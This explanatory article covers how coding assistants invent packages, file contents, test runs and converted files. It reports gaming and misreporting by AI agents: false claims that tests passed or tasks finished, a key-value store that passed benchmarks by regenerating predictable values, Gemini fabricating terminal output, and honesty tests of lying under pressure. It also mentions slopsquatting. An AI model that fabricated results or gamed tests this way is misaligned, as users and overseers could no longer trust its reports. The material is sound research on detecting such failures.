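# Hallucinated artefacts in code-generation sessions: how language models invent files, functions and outputs

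## What an invented artefact is and which record exposes it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software. In a coding session, a person describes a task, and the model writes some code, has other programs run it, reads the output and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The model sometimes refers to things that do not exist. It may import a code library that nobody has published, describe a file it has never seen, or report test results when no test ran. Researchers usually call this hallucination, the word they also use when a chatbot makes up a historical date. In coding, though, a person can nearly always check the model's claim against some record.

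In a made-up session, a user asks a coding assistant to write a script that loads the settings described in a JavaScript project's `docs/settings.md`, and then to run the project's tests. The model requests and receives a list of the project's files. It then writes a script whose first line loads a package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, and reports that `settings.md` describes three settings (a database address, a port and a secret key), that the script loads them all, and that all 12 tests pass. But npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages, has no package by that name, and the model never opened `settings.md` or ran any tests. The package name comes from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), in which 16 of 17 models wrote code for the package when a request named it.

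A model in such a session only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. To get the list of files, it wrote a tool call, which is a request to run a program. The harness, the software around the model, ran the program and returned its output as a tool result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

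The harness also controls what enters the context, which is the text and images available to the model when it generates its next words. In the example, the context held the user's request, the list of file names and the model's own earlier output. It included the name `settings.md` but none of the file's contents, so the three settings cannot have come from the file. The transcript is the stored record of all messages, tool calls and tool results. In this example, it has one call that lists the files and one that saves the script, but none that opens `settings.md` or starts a test. In longer sessions, the harness may replace the early part of the context with a summary (compaction), while the transcript keeps the original.

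An artefact is anything a session should contain or produce, such as a file, a package, a function, an image, the output of a command or a test result. An invented artefact is something the model presents as real although it does not exist or was never in the session. `dotenv-vault-lite` is invented because it does not exist. `settings.md` is on the user's disk, but its contents never reached the session, so the model's account of them is an invention even if the three settings are correct.

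### Telling an invention from a bug

Plenty of wrong code contains nothing invented. Dasu and colleagues distinguish such code from code with invented content by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix it without changing the real libraries, algorithms and facts it relies on.

Quicksort is a standard algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen value. If a model writes it with the boundary of the split off by one, the list comes out in the wrong order. This is an error, because the algorithm is real and changing the boundary fixes the code. But if a program imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, debugging can't make the import work, and it has to be replaced with something else. In the paper's terms, this is a hallucination, and the module is an invented artefact.

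Classification is harder when the function is real but the model is wrong about what it does. For these cases, Dasu and colleagues add a rule that counts the mistake as an error if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour the function does not have. Suppose a user asks for a script that generates password-reset codes, and the model uses `random.choice` from Python's standard library. That function is fine for a game, but an attacker may be able to predict its output, and Python's documentation warns against using the module for security. If the model just uses the function, the poor choice is an error, even though the repair means swapping in another module, so the debugger test alone does not quite settle the case. If the model adds a comment that `random.choice` is cryptographically secure, the case is a hallucination,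 even though the code is the same, because the comment claims a property the function lacks.

Both scripts are equally unsafe, but the comment changes the verdict because it takes away the reader's reason to look the function up. Dasu and colleagues make a similar point about a model that attributed a nonexistent npm package to Microsoft, which made checking the registry seem unnecessary.

Papers define hallucination in code differently, so their hallucination rates cannot be compared without checking what each one counted. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) define hallucinations as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They measure code against existing libraries, programming interfaces and whatever the user provided, and they leave out syntax errors, which they compare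 to grammar mistakes. These criteria agree with the debugger test, but they also count calls that pass a library function the wrong type of data. The debugger test would class many of these as ordinary errors, because the function exists and changing one argument fixes the call. Miranda-Pena and colleagues do not adopt an earlier definition by Tian and colleagues, which treats code errors in general as a type of hallucination.

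### Gamed tests and lies

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under a given key. The agent delivered six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, and the agent's code regenerated them instead of storing them. The agent invented nothing, because the code existed and the tests ran and passed. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports something similar in agents that could consult the tests while they worked. They satisfied the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library the user had requested dead or absent. If such an agent then describes a missing library as finished, that library is an invented artefact, so one session can contain both problems.

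Krentsel and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from hallucination by what the agent does to the task. Reward hacking, the usual name for gaming a test, exploits a gap in the requirements or the test environment, while hallucination adds something that was never there, such as a nonexistent interface or an unrequested rule that the store should drop entries older than thirty days. They also define hallucination by the fabrication itself, regardless of whether the code passes the tests, so the import of `dotenv-vault-lite` still counts when the program crashes on its first line and everybody notices.

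Lying is a separate matter because it depends on what the model believes to be true, and developers test for it separately. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarises several honesty tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5. One asked the model factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. Another, MASK, measured whether the model would state something it believed to be false under pressure from a user or its instructions. A review of about 4,100 simulated sessions looked for misleading behaviour, including false claims to have finished a task.

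Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight misleading behaviours, including false claims of finished work, but it stuck to its beliefs under pressure less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows much the same pattern. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task, but it was less honest under pressure than recent models. Although this is one developer testing its own models, the results suggest that inventing and lying are different behaviours, and that training can reduce one while increasing the other.

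Someone judging a session can check for any kind of invented artefact without deciding what the model intended. In the example, it is very hard to establish whether the model meant to deceive when it wrote that 12 tests passed, but the check is only whether the transcript contains a test run. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) applies this kind of check to coding agents, using counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare the final message with the agent's own command log.

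### Four kinds and their records

Later in the example session, the user asks for a PNG of a diagram of the program that the model drew earlier that day as an SVG. An SVG is a text file that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, while a PNG stores a picture as a grid of pixels. Instead of converting the file, the model draws a new diagram that looks roughly like the old one, saves it as a PNG and presents it as the same drawing. The session now contains one example of each kind of invented artefact.

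| Kind | Example from the session | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Names: packages, functions, options | `dotenv-vault-lite` | The package registry, or the library as installed |
| Inputs: files, attachments | The contents of `settings.md` | The context |
| Events: commands run, tests passed | "All 12 tests pass" | The transcript |
| Converted products: the same drawing or document in another format | The PNG of the diagram | The source file, here the SVG |

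Some records are more conclusive than others. If a package is missing from the registry, the model invented it, but a listed package may be unrelated to the one the model described. Dasu and colleagues found a model recommending `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the package with that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015. Attackers also register names that models tend to invent, a practice known as slopsquatting. The registry is little help for checking functions and options. That requires the installed library, since a function may exist in one version and not in another.

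Events often leave a second record besides the transcript. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, in a coding session, the transcript shows whether a command ran, but someone has to look on the disk to see whether the file it should have produced is there now.

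### How Agent-Diff's categories fit

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark of office work, divides hallucinations more finely. It tested nine models on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The models worked by writing code, and the benchmark scored each run by comparing the service's database before and after. A language model then read 4,032 of the transcripts and labelled the errors, with separate labels for several types of hallucination.

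One of their runs shows how the labels work. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub, a shared collection of files in the storage service Box, and add a set of evaluation results to it. It had no documentation for hubs, so it found the eight files, tried to attach them to a different kind of collection, and got back a reply with empty fields. It looked at the existing collections and found only one, called Favorites. It then reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. The run scored 0 out of 8.

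Agent-Diff calls the claim of success an outcome hallucination, a false report of completion despite evidence to the contrary. The claim to have created the hub is an action hallucination, because no call in the transcript creates one. Treating the hub as if it now exists is a state hallucination. All three are invented events, which the transcript and the contents of the Box account together expose.

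Context hallucination, a reference to information found nowhere in the prompt, the transcript or the service's replies, corresponds to an invented input. Capability hallucination can involve either an invented name or an invented input. If a model calls a nonexistent endpoint (an address at which a service accepts requests), it has invented a name, which can be checked against the service's documentation. If it claims a tool the harness never gave it, it has misdescribed its own context, so the error belongs with invented inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also counts claims to tools that were not provided as input hallucinations, along with invented content from missing inputs.

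Agent-Diff has a further label, parameter hallucination, for invented values such as IDs and timestamps. In a Slack run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct message, received the channel ID DUPUX56JRI2, and two steps later used D01L06A7W3N, which Slack could not find. No public registry lists such IDs, so the record to check is the earlier tool result. The labelling model found hallucination in 36.8% of runs, but that figure excludes invented parameter values, which Pysklo and colleagues group with other parameter errors.

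Their instructions to the labelling model also distinguish inventing from forgetting and guessing. An agent that repeats a step it has already completed has forgotten something, and one that assumes a default value without looking it up has guessed. The same value counts as an invented artefact if the model presents it as known, but not if the model labels it as a guess.

None of the labels is designed for the output of a conversion. Outcome hallucination comes closest, but it requires evidence that the task was not completed. Here the task appears complete, because the PNG is on the disk and opens, and the transcript contains the command that saved it. Only comparing the redrawn diagram with the SVG reveals that a box has moved or an arrow is missing.

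## Why a model fills a gap instead of reporting it

In the example session, the model could have written that it had not opened `settings.md` or run the tests. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models often invent what is missing instead. Some of the evidence is mathematical, some comes from measurements inside small models, and some is only a transcript that seems to show a proposed cause. The causes overlap, so a single invention may have more than one.

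### Likely text and true text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the context. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to text like its training data. A false sentence that closely resembles true ones can therefore get nearly as high a probability as a true one. After `npm install`, a few common JavaScript words joined by hyphens are likely text even if nobody has published a package by that name. Similarly, a line reporting that 12 tests passed is likely to follow a test command, even if no test ran.

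Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how many errors to expect from this stage even when the training data contain none. They compare writing statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can double as a sorter, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the facts are such that this sorter makes many mistakes, the model must also write many false statements. In symbols, the bound is

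error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For a person's birthday, V/E is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that it's small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's training score.

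Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and very hard when there is none, as with birthdays. For facts without a pattern, the paper derives a second bound: the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

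Code contains both regular patterns and arbitrary facts. The grammar of an import statement is regular, and a model sees it millions of times. Whether a package called `dotenv-vault-lite` exists is closer to an arbitrary fact like a birthday, since a name can follow JavaScript programmers' habits even if no such package exists. This applies Kalai and colleagues' argument to package names, which they did not test. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a consistent conclusion, that models are more likely to invent things when they work with private code and proprietary programming interfaces, which they have rarely or never seen in training. The contents of one user's `settings.md` are an extreme case of such unseen material.

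Kalai and colleagues reject the explanation that models invent things because they predict one word at a time. Their bounds hold for any model fitted to the overall distribution of language, and they point out that people also produce one word at a time. The bounds don't make invention inevitable in a finished product, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise prints "I don't know", never invents anything. Pretraining explains why models produce plausible falsehoods, but not why an assistant still does so after further training intended partly to stop it.

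### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

To answer the second question, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers grade models. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares this grading to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may be right but a blank always scores zero.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being correct. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better, even if the chance of being correct is only 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing at 10% averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so abstaining is better.

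The same calculation works for any penalty. If p is the chance that the answer is right and k is the number of points lost for a wrong one, the average score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so a model should answer only when its confidence is above that level. An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

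| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Value of a 10% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the threshold in the instructions for every question. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses could each be right, depending on the unstated penalty, and developers have no agreed behaviour to aim for.

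Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, so admitting ignorance scored no better than a wrong answer. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its patch makes the project's tests pass. An agent that stops and explains that it could not find the relevant function gets the same zero as an agent that submits nonsense. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search is inconclusive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy scores.

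The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score. There is less evidence that training on such tests has pushed real models towards this strategy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good outputs. This is one model, and its later training differed from its pretraining in many ways besides how its answers were scored. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing.

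The argument also explains some invented artefacts better than others. A guessed function name may be right, and the patch may then pass, but a false claim that 12 tests passed cannot help the patch, because SWE-bench's tests don't check the model's closing message. Inventing a test run is rewarded only if a person or another model grades the report itself. That does happen, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

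### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Other research looks inside the model for what determines whether it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns that a researcher can try to interpret. They found that some of these patterns track whether the model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about. By strengthening these patterns, they could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent attributes for entities it didn't.

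Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a circuit that is normally on pushes it to respond that it has too little information. For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. Nothing suppresses the circuit when the question is about an unknown "Michael Batkin", so the model declines. When Anthropic's researchers switched on the "known answer" signal by hand during the Batkin question, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

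The same thing can happen without intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the signal may still become active and suppress the default refusal. The model then has to answer, and it produces something plausible. Something similar may happen with code, since a library's name may have appeared thousands of times in the training data without the model having learned the function that a task requires. But Anthropic's example concerned people, and the company cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

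Later work on other models supports the general idea that signs of a missing answer can be present without stopping the model from answering. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The tests included questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed, much like a session with a missing file. Before the model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of its most likely token for starting an answer and its most likely token for starting an admission of ignorance. The higher score predicted what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

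The models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The lean was usually weaker than on answerable questions, so the models' internal activity carried information about what they could not answer. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in the earlier layers built up a push towards answering, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier that read these components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding when to abstain than the models' own scores, so the models were not fully using the information they had.

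Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three still smaller models factual questions, some about obscure events and some about events after their training data ended. In two models, the internal state before the first word of the answer was a better predictor than the question's wording alone of whether the model would refuse or make something up. For the third, Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on these questions was too small to distinguish from noise.

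Kazei also pushed the internal state of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, so that its replies nearly always began with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those replies became actual refusals, and the rest went back to supplying an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state also led to refusals about a third of the time. Pushing the state the other way turned most refusals into inventions but left correct answers intact, so the push seems to affect how the model starts its reply and not its stored knowledge. Kazei found no distinct internal pattern for making things up, and invention in this model looks like an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing.

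This differs from Anthropic's account of Claude, where refusal is the default. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and it never refused questions about obscure older facts. The default probably depends on how each developer trained its model. These studies show how a model can answer despite a gap in its knowledge, but none examined a coding session, so they don't show that the same circuits are involved when an agent invents a package.

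### A bias towards acting

Coding agents can also produce work that nobody needs. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a test called FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench tasks. They fixed the bug in each project with the correct patch, then gave the agent the original bug report. Agents could add tests or edit comments and documentation, but any other change counted as a failure.

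The five models tested made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 57.6% when it ran in Sorcar, an open-source harness. The conditions were favourable, because the agents had a working test environment and a project history whose last entry was the fix. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and left the agents to set up the environment themselves, Sonnet 4.6 fell to 50.0% and GPT-5.4 mini to 52.5%.

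The wording of the request mattered a great deal, as these rates of correctly leaving the code alone show:

| Instruction given with the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

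Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, although Sonnet 4.6 then discovered more often that the bug was gone. It acknowledged this at almost the same rate under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), but refrained from editing much more often when told that making no change was acceptable. In about a quarter of the transcripts that ended in unnecessary edits under the plain bug report, the agent explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.4 labelled the transcripts, and its labels agreed only moderately well with those of human readers. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

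Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, and suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. They did not test that explanation by training a model differently. Another of their experiments suggests that the label is too simple. They took 150 tasks, applied a faulty patch written by a weaker model, and left the bug in place. The agents should have edited this code, but when given the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 70.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The instruction that had worked best on fixed code raised those figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. A simple bias toward editing would have led to edits here too. The agents seem to have had at least as much trouble telling whether the code worked as they had avoiding unnecessary edits.

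The results on unnecessary edits are relevant to invention because they show agents delivering a patch when "this is already fixed" would have been a true and sufficient reply. A user who asks for a summary of a missing file puts the model in much the same position. However, an unnecessary edit isn't an invented artefact, since the changed lines exist. Nor is it a hallucination as Krentsel and colleagues define the term, because the false premise came from the user's outdated report and not from the agent.

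### When the information drops out of the context

In a long session, the harness can also create a gap by removing information the model needs. It may cut the middle out of a long file to save space, leaving the model with only the beginning and the end. Compaction may leave a function's exact name out of the summary, so the model has to look it up again or guess. It can also drop the original of a drawing that the user later asks for in another format. Some systems also discard the model's earlier reasoning between turns, which the research group Transluce has suggested as one possible reason why OpenAI's o3 described commands it had never run.

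The report on the best-documented case of a model losing information does not mention any invention, although it is reasonable to expect that such a loss would lead to it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives three causes for the worse results that users of its coding tool had noticed. One was a change made on 26 March. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost.

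The model kept working with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices. According to Anthropic, users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic's post did not mention invented files or results, possibly because the bug deleted the reasons for past actions but not the files and outputs themselves. Anthropic did not investigate that question, and the lack of such reports is weak evidence that the model invented nothing. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, got past code reviews and automated tests, and took Anthropic more than a week to track down. Users could not easily see it because the harness made the deletions and the model's replies still read normally.

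### One invention leading to the next

A transcript published in 2025 shows what can happen when a model fills such a gap. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, ran three models on SWE-bench with only a command line and had professional programmers study the failures. The company chose this case because it was striking, and it has a commercial interest in its argument that better training can prevent such failures. The quoted steps are still useful because they show where each false belief entered the session.

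The bug was in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. When a user saved a table as a web page, the library ignored the requested formats and printed every number at full precision. The correct fix adds two lines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right file, `html.py`, and tried to open it. The file was too long for the harness to show in full, so it returned only the beginning and the end, with a clear warning that the middle was missing.

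Gemini wrote that it had reviewed the file. It correctly named the class and method containing the bug, although neither name was in the text it had received. Surge AI thinks Gemini probably remembered them from training. Gemini also wrote that the class was built on another class, `BaseWriter`, which does not exist. A programmer might well have chosen that name, and it appeared between the two correct ones.

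Over the next few turns, Gemini invented a column-formatting method for `BaseWriter` and wrote out its code line by line, as if quoting it. Meanwhile, it had requested the file that was supposed to contain this code, but the harness had again cut out everything relevant. Gemini based its repair on the invented method, planning to replace one call in `html.py` with a call to `get_str_vals`. A function by that name does exist, but it doesn't accept the argument Gemini planned to pass or do what Gemini described. Only the line to be replaced came from text Gemini had seen.

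Gemini needed a line number to make the replacement. It wrote commands in its reasoning and made up the terminal's output instead of running a real command. The invented outputs put the line at 365, then 364, then 362. Gemini settled on 362, but the line was at 440.

An error then led Gemini to run a real search, which gave the correct position. It accepted the new number but kept the plan. When Python reported that `get_str_vals` had received too many arguments, Gemini speculated that something had altered the function while the program was running. Later attempts failed because of undefined names and bad indentation, but Gemini repeatedly wrote that the logic of its fix was sound. It gave up after 39 turns, having changed 693 lines. It finally reported that it had failed, but attributed the failure to the indentation.

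One early error could produce so many later ones because the model's own output stays in its context. Once the context included the sentence about `BaseWriter`, a `BaseWriter` method became likely text, and so did the method's code. Gao and colleagues list a related problem, exposure bias, among the main causes of hallucination in code. In training, a model mostly learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it partly wrote itself, including its mistakes. Gemini could have traced the problem back to its first assumption after each real error message, but each time it changed only the latest step.

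Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar start on the same task, assuming relationships between classes that did not exist. When its code crashed, it went back to the files, found that its assumptions about the library were wrong and eventually produced the correct fix. GPT-5 noticed that part of the file was missing, read that part before going on and solved the task at the first attempt. Invention was therefore avoidable even with a truncated file. The transcript does not show which of the other causes led Gemini to guess, and one run per model is too few to show how often any of them would do the same again. Surge AI points out that Gemini could have caught the first mistake just by searching the project for the name `BaseWriter`.

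## Checking that packages and functions exist

Searching for `BaseWriter` settles the question because the class would have to be in the project's own files. Most names in generated code refer to something outside the project, such as a package in a public registry or a function inside that package. Checking them takes five steps:

1. List every import and install line.
2. Look each name up in the registry.
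3. If the name is there, check the package's age, publisher and source repository.
4. Install the package in isolation.
5. Confirm that each function and parameter exists in the installed version.

How much effort this deserves depends on how often models invent names, and researchers have measured that in two very different ways.

### How often models introduce a false name

The usual baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code by giving 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages a sample needed, they collected the names in its install commands and asked the model that wrote it to list the packages, once from the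 code and once from the original question. They then compared the names with those on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while CodeLlama 7B invented 26% of its Python packages and 36% of its JavaScript packages. All these percentages are of packages named, not of code samples.

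Many of the invented package names recurred when the same question was asked again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The same false name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. A name that keeps recurring is far more useful to an attacker than one that appears at random. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

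A spelling checker would catch few of the invented package names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half were at least six characters away from any. Some 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem in two open models. The table gives the share of packages that each model invented.

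| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Adding relevant package names to the prompt | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Further training on answers with valid packages | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Further training worked best, but it lowered the models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The paper's abstract describes the methods as maintaining code quality, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek Coder losing about half its score.

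The self-check helped CodeLlama so little because that model classifies most names as valid. Three of the four models tested on this distinguished real names from invented ones more than 75% of the time. That's well above chance, but a registry lookup is free and much more reliable than asking the model again.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The share of packages that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 2.15% to 3.39% of responses contained at least one. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, was at 4.80%, so the wide gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading models. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

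These figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Churilov had first compared the names with 2025 package lists, which lacked newer packages, and had counted some correct import lines as inventions. Both mistakes are easy to repeat when checking a session by hand.

The 2026 rates are close to those of the best models in 2024, but the comparison is rough because the studies shared questions but collected package names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model for a list. This difference may also have contributed to the older models inventing more packages in JavaScript, while all five newer ones invented more in Python.

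Neither study measured coding sessions. The models answered single questions without tools, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself. How often an invented package is still in the code at the end of a session is unknown.

### When the request contains the false name

In both of these studies, the models produced the false names, whereas Dasu and colleagues put a false name or impossible demand into the request and measured whether the model noticed. They wrote 270 impossible requests. One asks for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are, which is mathematically impossible. Another asks for the Rust package `serde_ultra`, which nobody has published. For comparison, they added 91 solvable requests, each differing from an impossible one by a small edit, such as a real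 package in place of the fictional one.

Claude Opus 4.6 classified 6,137 responses from seventeen open-weight models (6.7 to 671 billion parameters) and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. On the impossible requests, 54% of responses contained invented content, 31% were refusals, and 15% were sound answers, such as code that silently corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they were not holding back refusals to strike a sensible balance between inventing content and refusing solvable requests.

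Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but less so at recognising false names:

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

For nonexistent packages and features, the link between model size and invented content was too weak to rule out chance at the usual threshold. The smaller models also ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, two OpenAI models that share a training recipe. The larger one invented content slightly less often on impossible tasks (26% of responses against 30%) but no less often on false names (80% against 79%). Unlike a well-known theorem, which appears in many textbooks,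 the fact that a package was never published isn't recorded in any text.

Only MiniMax-M3 did much better on false names, at 31% overall and 50% for npm and Rust packages. It reasons at great length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of which were solvable, it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

The models correctly handled misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but they accepted fictional npm packages with well-formed names 94% of the time. They also made things up more often when a request presented the task as an example for internal documentation (64% of cases) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%). This 21-point gap is uncertain, with a range of 8 to 34 points, because each request appeared in only one wording. Still, it is a reason for extra care with agents that take their tasks from an issue tracker, where most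 requests read like approved routine work.

Two thirds of the invented answers came without any warning. Another 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but gave the code anyway. Such a warning is easy to miss above a page of code that looks like it works.

Rates of 94% and 4% can both be right because they measure different things. Churilov's figure is the share of false names among all the packages a model mentions while answering ordinary questions, most of which need only well-known packages. Dasu and colleagues counted responses to requests chosen so that any attempt to comply would be an invention. The models also differed. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models and included several from 2023 and 2024.

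DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in both studies, and its results show how much the question matters. In Churilov's test, 2.93% of the JavaScript packages it named did not exist. In the other test, it went along with all 22 requests for fictional npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek may have switched the model behind its service around the time of Churilov's run, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same model. A package name from a colleague's message or an old ticket therefore needs looking up as much as one the model came up with, because the model will probably not flag a package that doesn't exist.

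### Listing the names and looking them up

The collected install lines name packages, while the import lines name modules, which are units of code inside packages. The two names often differ. For example, Python programmers install `scikit-image` but write `import skimage`. Someone who looks up `skimage` in PyPI is checking the wrong name, and someone who installs it gets the wrong package.

In Churilov's correction, between 144 and 207 of each model's supposed inventions were correct imports of real packages. The revised rule accepts an import if a published table of module names links it to an existing package. A name in an install command must still match an existing package exactly, because the installer fetches whatever has that name.

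The list will also be incomplete if it covers only the code. Packages can enter a project through a requirements file or less common installers, and Churilov's extraction missed both. Dasu and colleagues found that 18% of the invented answers about nonexistent packages and features contained ordinary code that used only real libraries, and the fictional name appeared only in a comment or an explanation.

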